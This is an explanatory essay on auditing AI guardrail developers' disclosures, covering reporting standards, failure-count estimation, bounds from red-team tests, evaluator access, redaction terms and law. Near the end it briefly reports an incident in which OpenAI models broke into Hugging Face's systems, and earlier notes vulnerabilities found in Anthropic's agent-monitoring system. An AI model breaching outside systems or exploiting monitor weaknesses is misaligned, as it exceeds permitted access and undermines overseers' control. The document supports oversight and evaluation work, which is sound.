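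Other criteria cover whether the developer set its score thresholds before or after testing, and whether it preregistered what evidence would have changed its conclusions. But a developer gets the same credit for saying it did not preregister this as for saying it did. Most criteria apply separately to each test in the report, so a developer that leaves out an entire test loses little, although one criterion gives credit for briefly describing any other important evidence. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can score well.

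Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, focus on the circumstances of a test, such as who ran it, what access they had and who paid them. They scored 20 reports on leading AI models from 0 to 2 on nine items, with an average of 0.86. The reports scored highest on stating limitations, at 1.30, but averaged only 0.35 on the testers' access and resources and 0.15 on how the testers were selected and paid. So the reports usually included some limitations but rarely gave enough information to judge how hard anyone had looked for them.

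*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach and makes gaps visible. It proposes a form with fixed fields, which show "N.A." if the developer has published nothing. The paper's example for Qwen3-4B-Base, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, has scores on 11 capability benchmarks and "N.A." in every field for safety tests and third-party risk assessments. The form doesn't explain why this information is missing. *EvalCards* also proposes that developers publish a procedure and timetable for handling challenges to their claims.

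*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a working database of more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. It reports a median "documentation completeness" of 10.7%, which is the share of descriptive fields filled in for a benchmark. This differs from disclosure completeness, because a developer could fill in every field and still hide its worst result.

They also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers seldom have a second figure to compare. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A database like this could also make a missing result easier to notice if nearly every other guardrail had a score on the same test.

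| Proposal | Would it reveal an omitted result? |
|---|---|
| Preregistration | Yes, if the developer registered the test |
| STREAM | Sometimes, because the developer must report alternative conditions or deny testing them |
| EvalCards | It would show a blank, without the reason for it |
| Evaluation Cards | Only by comparison with other models or other sources |
| Audit Cards | No, but readers could better judge the testers' independence and access |

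Ghosh and colleagues leave it to preregistration systems to record commitments made before a test, because the documents their software reads seldom include them. The two approaches therefore complement each other.

### Estimating the failures nobody has listed

Preregistration can't reveal a failure that nobody planned to test for. To estimate how many such failures there are, an evaluator can use capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. They catch some animals, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If many of the second batch have marks, the first catch must have included a large share of the population. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), the method was introduced to software inspection in 1992 to estimate how many faults the inspectors had missed.

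Suppose a guardrail developer lists 12 types of failure. Auditors who haven't seen the list search for themselves and find 10, of which 4 are also on the developer's list. The developer had therefore found 40% of what the auditors found. If the auditors' 10 are a fair sample of all failure types, the developer has found about 40% of the total, which makes the total about 30:

total = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

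| | Auditors found it | Auditors missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer found it | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Developer missed it | 6 | 12 (estimated) | 18 (estimated) |
| Total | 10 | 20 (estimated) | 30 (estimated) |

Between them, the two teams know of 18 types, so about 12 remain undiscovered. If the developer names 3 types on its card, it has disclosed 25% of the types it knew of and about 10% of the estimated total.

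The estimate is rough because it depends on a small overlap. With 3 matches instead of 4, the estimated total would be 40, and with 5 it would be 24. Someone also has to judge which failures match, such as whether "misses attacks in Swahili" on the developer's list is the same failure as "misses attacks in African languages" on the auditors' list.

If there are no matches, the formula breaks down, because it divides by zero. A corrected version by the statistician Douglas Chapman avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end. In the case above it gives:

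total = (13 × 11) / 5 − 1 = 27.6

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) compared six versions of capture-recapture by simulation. It found that Chapman's version was best for deciding whether to inspect software again, and that this version led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting twice.

Even the corrected formula can mislead when one search was poor. *Context Engineering* (2026), which describes a method for working with AI systems, applies it to a case where one search found nothing and the other found 12 items. The formula returns 12, which implies that nothing is left to find, even though a search that found nothing gives no evidence of how thorough the other one was.

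### Why the estimate is often too low

The calculation assumes that the two teams search independently, but guardrail testers tend to use the same public test sets, copy the same published attacks and work mostly in English. They therefore find many of the same failures, which lowers the estimate. If neither team tests Swahili, failures in Swahili don't affect the calculation.

An odds ratio can measure how much the searches depend on each other. It divides the odds that the auditors find a failure the developer found by the odds that they find one the developer missed. In the table above, the ratio is (4 × 12) / (8 × 6) = 1, because the formula assumes independence. If the true ratio were 3, there would be 36 undiscovered types instead of 12 and 54 types in total, and the developer's 3 disclosures would cover less than 6% of them.

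The estimate can be too low even when the teams work independently, because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose a guardrail has 60 types of failure, and each team has a 60% chance of finding each of the 10 easy types and a 10% chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones. On average, each team will find 6 easy types and 5 hard ones, and the teams will have about 4 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 30, half the true number, because the overlap consists almost entirely of easy failures and provides very little information about the hard ones.

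Real inspections show the same bias. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested the method on inspections of software requirements documents and found that it generally underestimated the number of faults. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the underestimate could be substantial. They recommend a version that allows some faults to be harder to find than others.

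This seems less encouraging than the 1999 simulation, but the two studies tested the method for different uses. An estimate can be inaccurate as a count and still be good enough to show that more inspection is needed. For a guardrail with one developer and one team of auditors, an estimate of "about 30" is best read as "probably at least 30".

More search teams would help. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies capture-recapture to software tested by many people, treating each batch of their reports as a separate capture. In its worked example, six batches contain 12 different bugs, 7 of which appear in only one batch, and the predicted total is 24. When most bugs have been found only once, there are probably many more to find.

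Auditors can also push the estimate too high if they have read the model card and deliberately look for weaknesses it doesn't mention, because they will find few of the developer's failures again. This is a sensible way to find new problems, but it makes the count unreliable. An evaluator who wants to do both should run a blind search first, before reading the model card. The guardrail must also stay the same throughout.

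### What a clean test proves

Auditors may find no failures of a particular kind, and the developer may then want to claim that there are none. Suppose they make 300 independent attempts to get a certain type of harmful text past a guardrail, and it catches them all. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

A true rate above 1% would make the clean result even less likely, so the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean attempts.

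The same limit applies to false alarms. A guardrail that flags none of 300 harmless prompts could still have a false positive rate of 1%, which would mean 99 false alarms among the 9,900 harmless prompts in the earlier example.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much can be concluded when tests try to make an AI model produce harmful output and find none. Kaur defends these clean results against critics who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. For a harm that occurs about 1% of the time, a suite of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of missing it, and seven of the eight suites Kaur examined are large enough. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, a suite of 520 prompts has a 59.4% chance of finding nothing. For much rarer harms, no test of a practical size would be enough.

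These figures assume that attempts are independent, but test prompts often come in families. If the 300 attempts were 30 attacks with ten wordings each, a guardrail that caught one wording of an attack would probably catch most of the others. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation within it. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 attempts count as about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide.

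The problem is worse when a human expert adapts each attempt to the result of the last. Kaur argues that a hundred such attempts are a single trial, because they all follow one line of attack. A second trial would require a different tester to start from scratch. A developer that claimed its guardrail had survived "300 attempts" by three experts would have three trials, far too few for a bound of 1%.

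The bound also applies only to the kind of input the auditors tested. A guardrail that catches 300 direct requests in English may miss half of the same requests in Swahili or in disguised text. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real messages. The messages were a sample of ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks.

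A clean result also means little if the testers would have missed the fault. They can check this with a positive control, a tool known to have the fault, such as an older version of the guardrail with a documented weakness. Suppose a team's method finds the fault in 90% of trials on faulty guardrails and wrongly reports it in 10% of trials on sound ones. One clean trial then multiplies the odds that the guardrail is sound by nine. If the false-positive rate is 85% instead, a clean trial multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A high success rate on faulty guardrails therefore isn't enough to show that a method's clean results are informative.

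Developers rarely publish enough detail for readers to do these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and tests. None of the documents gave the information needed to correct for related prompts.

### Severity and padding

Disclosure completeness so far counts all failures equally, so a developer can get the same score by admitting its worst faults or its most trivial ones. An evaluator could instead weight each failure by severity. Suppose the developer recorded 12 failures: 2 severe ones weighted 10 each, 4 moderate ones weighted 3 each, and 6 minor ones weighted 1 each. The weights add up to 38.

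| Failures named on the card | Unweighted completeness | Weighted completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minor | 25% | 3 / 38 = 8% |
| 2 severe and 1 moderate | 25% | 23 / 38 = 61% |

The weights are open to dispute. A failure to catch violent stories matters more to a children's site than to a publisher of thrillers, and a hospital may care more about false alarms than either of them does. It makes sense to agree on the weights before anyone compares the developer's records with its card, so that neither side can adjust the weights to suit the result. An evaluator could also publish separate scores for different kinds of buyer.

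Severity should also affect the amount of testing. Kaur uses a loss ratio, the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. Suppose a regulator initially considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. With a loss ratio of 10, the regulator should ask for 458 attempts without a failure. With a ratio of 100, the number rises to 915. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05% at that same ratio would require 9,204.

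Developers have a reason to game any published score, and an obvious way to do it is to pad the list of failures. The developer with 12 recorded failures could log another 88 trivial ones, such as slow responses to empty messages, and publish them all. If it still disclosed only 3 minor failures from the original 12, its unweighted score would rise from 25% to 91%. Even the weighted score would be 72% (91 out of 126) if each trivial fault counted as minor, although the developer had disclosed neither of its severe failures. Readers who saw 91 faults might also assume that the list was complete.

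A separate count of severe failures, here zero disclosed out of two, would be harder to game. The developer might respond by classifying fewer failures as severe, so somebody else should do the classifying. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent a similar problem in STREAM by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. For example, they ask about the question-writers' expertise rather than asking whether a report describes how a test was developed. For a guardrail failure, the equivalent would be to give credit only if the developer states the condition, the error rate and the number of texts tested.

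A developer could also make its disclosure look more complete by splitting one disclosed weakness into ten entries, one for each language, and combining everything it withheld under "other errors". The person who groups the failures should therefore work from the full record without knowing which ones appear on the card.

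## How outside evaluators can check a disclosure

Outside evaluators can test a guardrail with access to the guardrail alone, but to audit its disclosure they also need the developer's test plans, logs and internal findings, so that they can compare what the developer published with what it knew.

The two are easy to confuse. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), has had to correct this mistake about its own work. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it wrote that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because its early work on them consisted of informal pilots. Its later reviews of frontier developers' risk reports come much closer to auditing a disclosure, and much of their procedure would also work for a guardrail's model card.

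### An audit in four steps

The auditor first has to obtain the test record. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on three kinds of nonpublic evidence from Anthropic: existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. The documents included the unredacted report and an internal team's draft review of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions answers to more than two dozen questions among the evidence from an earlier review. The internal review is probably the most useful of these for checking a disclosure, since it can prove that the developer knew of a weakness before publishing.

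For a guardrail, the auditor would ask for every test run, with its date, model version, threshold and test set. Test plans, drafts of the model card and outsiders' reports of weaknesses would help too. The developer could hand over an incomplete log, so the auditor should draw a random sample from some separate record, such as the list of jobs run on the company's computers, and look up each one in the log. Suppose the developer ran 100 tests and deleted 10 of them from the log. If the auditor samples 20 of the 100 jobs, the chance that all 20 are in the log is:

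90/100 × 89/99 × … × 71/81 = 9.5%

The sample has about a 90% chance of exposing the deletions, but the chance falls to 20% if the developer deleted only one test. An interview with the person who ran the test might reveal a single embarrassing result that sampling would probably miss.

The second step is to match each result in the log with the published text, and each published claim with the log. An invented guardrail might produce entries like these:

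| In the log | On the model card | Auditor's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of 43% in Swahili | "Performance may vary by language" | Known, but described vaguely |
| Recall of 95% at a false positive rate of 4%, and 71% at 1% | Only the first figure | Selective reporting, unless there is a good reason |
| A third of harmless medical questions flagged | Nothing | Omitted |
| Recall of 52% on a test set that proved to be full of wrong labels | Nothing | Omitted for a good reason |
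| No tests on legal text | "Robust across domains, including law" | A claim without evidence |

An outsider with only the card could not have filled in the first column. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. That is a serious problem for an auditor who has only the tool. With the log, the auditor can at least report that the developer had a figure but published an adjective instead.

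A recent review of one of Anthropic's risk reports shows how much evaluators can learn by comparing the public and private versions. In the public version, dated August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly under two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read both versions, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

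The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out the company's doubt, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A guardrail developer could leave out similar doubt by writing that its false positive rate is "below 1%" when its best estimate is 0.98% and several internal tests came out higher.

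Third, the auditor runs new tests. Some should repeat a random sample of the logged tests to check that the log is accurate, and others should cover conditions missing from the log. The auditor has to record weaknesses the developer didn't know about separately from omissions, since the developer can't have concealed them. In March 2026, for example, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which are evidence about the system's security but not about Anthropic's candour.

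Finally, the auditor reports the omissions with the developer's reply. The developer should see a draft first, because auditors make mistakes, but there should be a deadline for replying, or the developer could delay the report indefinitely. The auditor also needs somewhere to publish that the developer doesn't control. COMPare depended on the journals it was criticising to publish its letters, and they rejected most of them.

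If a developer corrects its disclosure in response to an auditor's review, readers should still be able to see what the auditor thought of the first version. In May 2026, METR published both its original review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make (METR, 2026). An appendix to each explained the differences. If METR had published only the updated review, readers would have found it harder to work out what had changed.

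### What each level of access can reveal

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines the first two into three levels. The paper is about dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, so the last column here applies the levels to guardrails.

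| Level | Access to the model | Information | What an auditor could learn about a guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black box) | Inputs and outputs only | Minimal | Whether the published figures hold at the developer's own threshold |
| AL2 (grey box) | Some internals, such as the probabilities behind an answer | Substantial | How recall and the false positive rate change with the threshold |
| AL3 (white box) | Full, including the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | How the card compares with the developer's training data and internal results |

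A guardrail with downloadable weights doesn't fit any of the levels, because everyone gets AL3's access to the model but often little more than AL1's information. A spreadsheet of internal results would be more useful than the weights for checking a disclosure.

What evaluators can check also depends on how much time they have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while other evaluations have lasted more than 20 business days. A week is enough to run a guardrail on every public test set, but probably too short to obtain a log, find the gaps in it and interview people.

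Giving evaluators more access creates risks and extra work for the developer. The probabilities that a model returns can reveal details of its design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry one company's ideas to another. Access to safety classifiers is a particular concern because leaked knowledge of their weak points would help attackers. The developer's staff also have to spend time supervising. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these problems with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, audit trails and a single contact for the evaluators.

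None of the three levels guarantees a complete record, because the developer still decides what to hand over. An embedded assessment comes closer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an arrangement in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and food inspectors have long worked on site. An evaluator in the building can follow up an unexpected remark or look through a message channel, and is more likely to find a test that nobody thought to mention.

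Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators see whatever employees doing similar work can see. A developer that refuses a request should give the evaluator a specific reason. They also recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter, and a named senior employee accountable for the company's response. The developer would then publish its own report on which recommendations it intends to adopt.

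Evaluators who work on site may still not see everything. In July and August 2026, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

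For most guardrails, two evaluators with the test log, the job records and permission to interview the development team could do most of what an embedded assessment would do, perhaps in a couple of weeks. A permanent team of inspectors would be excessive because the model is small, the tests are quick, and some developers have only a few people working on the tool.

### The terms in force at Anthropic and OpenAI

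Anthropic announced its current arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The stated aim is to bring evaluators' understanding of a company's systems closer to the company's own. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Dmytro Syzov (2026) describes the publication terms in a report for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

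The terms that give examples of what Anthropic may redact are good ones for an audit of disclosure. None of the examples covers an embarrassing recall figure, so a company bound by the same terms would have trouble keeping such a figure out of a report.

But METR's largest publication since then, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November under a broader rule that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Under a rule this broad, a guardrail developer could remove any result it hadn't already published, which would defeat the purpose of the audit.

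METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, although they have to trust METR about what the missing material means.

An evaluator can also judge each redaction in a disclosure. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five redactions in Anthropic's report. Anthropic gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four. METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. The fifth was for public safety, and METR would have added "operational security" to the label. It thought that publishing any of the five passages would have hurt Anthropic in some way without greatly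 improving the public's understanding of the risk. Evaluators could apply the same check when guardrail developers say they are withholding a result to protect users from attackers.

An earlier review had weaker formal terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is sound, because the public would probably never hear of a vetoed review.

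OpenAI set out its own terms in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. "Confidential" could cover much more than the categories Anthropic lists, depending on how the contracts define it. Delays also matter for guardrails because many buyers choose a tool soon after its release and then keep it.

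These arrangements concern frontier models and internal systems, and neither company has announced that they cover the release of a guardrail. The closest they come is the monitoring of internal AI agents, where a monitor flags harmful behaviour much as a guardrail flags harmful text, but companies build these monitors for their own use and publish no model cards for them. There is also a precedent for reviewing work on downloadable models. In October 2025, the month OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, METR published a summary of its review of the methodology for gpt-oss, the family of models from which OpenAI made the guardrail. The guardrail's own limitations section has had no comparable public review.

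### Publishing a finding without a recipe

An auditor who reports a weakness also has to avoid giving attackers a way to exploit it. MLCommons, an industry and academic group that runs AI benchmarks, faced this problem when it measured how well eight open-weight language models resist jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group decided what to release.

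| Published | Withheld |
|---|---|
| The eleven kinds of harm tested and the number of prompts for each | The exact attack prompts |
| Broad families of attack and how well they worked | Reusable templates and the procedures for altering a prompt |
| How the group scored answers and checked the scoring | The code that carries out the attacks |
| Results, including where the attacks failed | The detailed settings of each attack |

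MLCommons keeps the withheld material so that authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine it under controlled conditions. It consults industry partners and others before deciding what to publish. Withholding attacks also prevents developers from training their models on them. Such training would raise the models' scores without making them much safer.

However, ordinary readers can't repeat the test. They have to trust the group, or whoever it lets in, and several of the paper's authors work for companies that make AI models, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Companies could also use the consultation to soften unwelcome results. A published record of who asked for which changes would make that harder.

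For a guardrail, an auditor could publish the condition in general terms, the number of texts tested, the recall, and the false positive rate on harmless texts altered in the same way. The developer and a reviewer acceptable to both sides would get the actual texts. The auditor can also publish a cryptographic hash of the test file, which is a short string computed from its contents. The hash reveals nothing useful about the texts, but it would no longer match if the auditor later changed even one character. If the developer disputes the result, the reviewer can confirm that the file is the one the auditor used.

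Evaluators need to protect confidential material themselves, since a leak would do more harm than an omission. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), every new project starts at the most restricted level, and whoever wants to share more must justify it. That default is sensible for dangerous research. In a disclosure audit, however, it could hide findings that are embarrassing but of no use to attackers, so the auditor should decide case by case what to share.

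### The evaluators' own interests

Evaluators also have reasons to report results selectively. An evaluator paid by the developer may be lenient to win the next contract, and one who sells a competing tool may be too harsh.

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a two-year experiment by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. A model card is harder to judge than a chimney's emissions, but an evaluator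 chosen and paid by the developer has the same conflict of interest.

No AI evaluator works under exactly this kind of system. Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. To limit the conflict of interest, it refuses work where the fee depends on the outcome, accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest in them. These rules address crude forms of influence but not the wish to be hired again. METR takes no money from AI companies and relies mainly on donations, although it uses large amounts of free access to their models. This approach avoids fees but makes the evaluator depend on donors, who may not want to pay for checks on a small company's content filter.

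Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is harder to remove. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that it isn't, because METR is too closely tied to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges writes that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

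METR published its disagreement about the warning threshold and told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence, which suggests that it doesn't simply protect the company. But Gyges is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement, and an evaluator who knows this may not raise every disagreement. Stricter rules on personal ties would help, but they would exclude many of the people who understand the technology well enough to audit it.

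Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose some protections that don't require new people. The developer and evaluators would agree in advance on access rights, legal protections and redaction rules, so the developer couldn't tighten them after a bad finding. Evaluators could take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body, and later to a government. These measures discourage developers from obstructing an audit, but they don't apply to a developer that never agrees to one.

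Competitors are useful evaluators because they can test a guardrail without the developer's permission, and they are often the first to publish a bad result. But the tester's own product tends to score best, as earlier comparisons of Prompt Guard showed. The simplest remedy is for competitors to release their test texts and scoring code, or show them to a neutral reviewer if they are dangerous. Buyers should also give more weight to a competitor's comparison of two products it doesn't sell.

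Even a disinterested researcher has a reason to publish attacks that work and drop the ones that don't, because a successful attack makes a better paper. Suppose a team tries 12 attacks on a guardrail. One gets 60% of harmful texts through and the other eleven get 5% through. The average is:

(60% + 11 × 5%) / 12 = 9.6%

If the team publishes only the first attack, buyers will think the guardrail is far more fragile than it usually is. If it publishes only the average, they will underestimate what a determined attacker could do. Buyers need both, along with the number of attacks tried.

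The MLCommons results show what readers gain when testers report their failures. Across all eight models, attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models had a mean increase of about 21 points. If each model counts equally, the average for the five larger ones was therefore close to zero:

(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5 ≈ −0.5

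Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues caution that this may reflect real robustness, but could also mean that the models misunderstood the altered prompts, reacted to their odd form, or were scored wrongly. They also disclosed that they had dropped a twelfth attack from the analysis because of a scoring problem. A paper that reported only the smaller models would have been accurate but left a very different impression.

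### What the law adds

General consumer protection law is the part of US law most likely to apply to a guardrail's advertised accuracy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims about almost any kind of product. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text, a tool that closely resembles a guardrail, as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, and that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the model to work well only on academic writing. The order became final in August 2025 and bars Workado from claiming that such products are effective unless it has competent and reliable evidence.

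The FTC could take the same approach to a guardrail developer that publishes a false headline figure. The case would be harder if the figure were true but left out something important. US law can treat an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase, but the FTC would have to show this, and a generic warning on the model card might help the developer's defence.

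Laws on frontier AI mostly miss guardrails because of their size. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, so a guardrail with 3 billion parameters, even if its developer had trained it on 15 trillion tokens, would have used:

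6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 2.7 × 10²³

That is less than a three-hundredth of the threshold.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models and to give them "appropriate" access. The code doesn't define "appropriate", but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues believe their three access levels match its standards. Confusingly, AL1, the most limited, corresponds to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. A small guardrail that only labels text would fall well outside this chapter.

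Illinois comes closest to requiring an audit. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to check whether they comply with the law's safety framework requirements. Those frameworks must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and how well its safeguards work. A guardrail that protects a frontier company's own chatbot could therefore come up in the audit as a safeguard, but the model card for a guardrail the company gives away probably would not.
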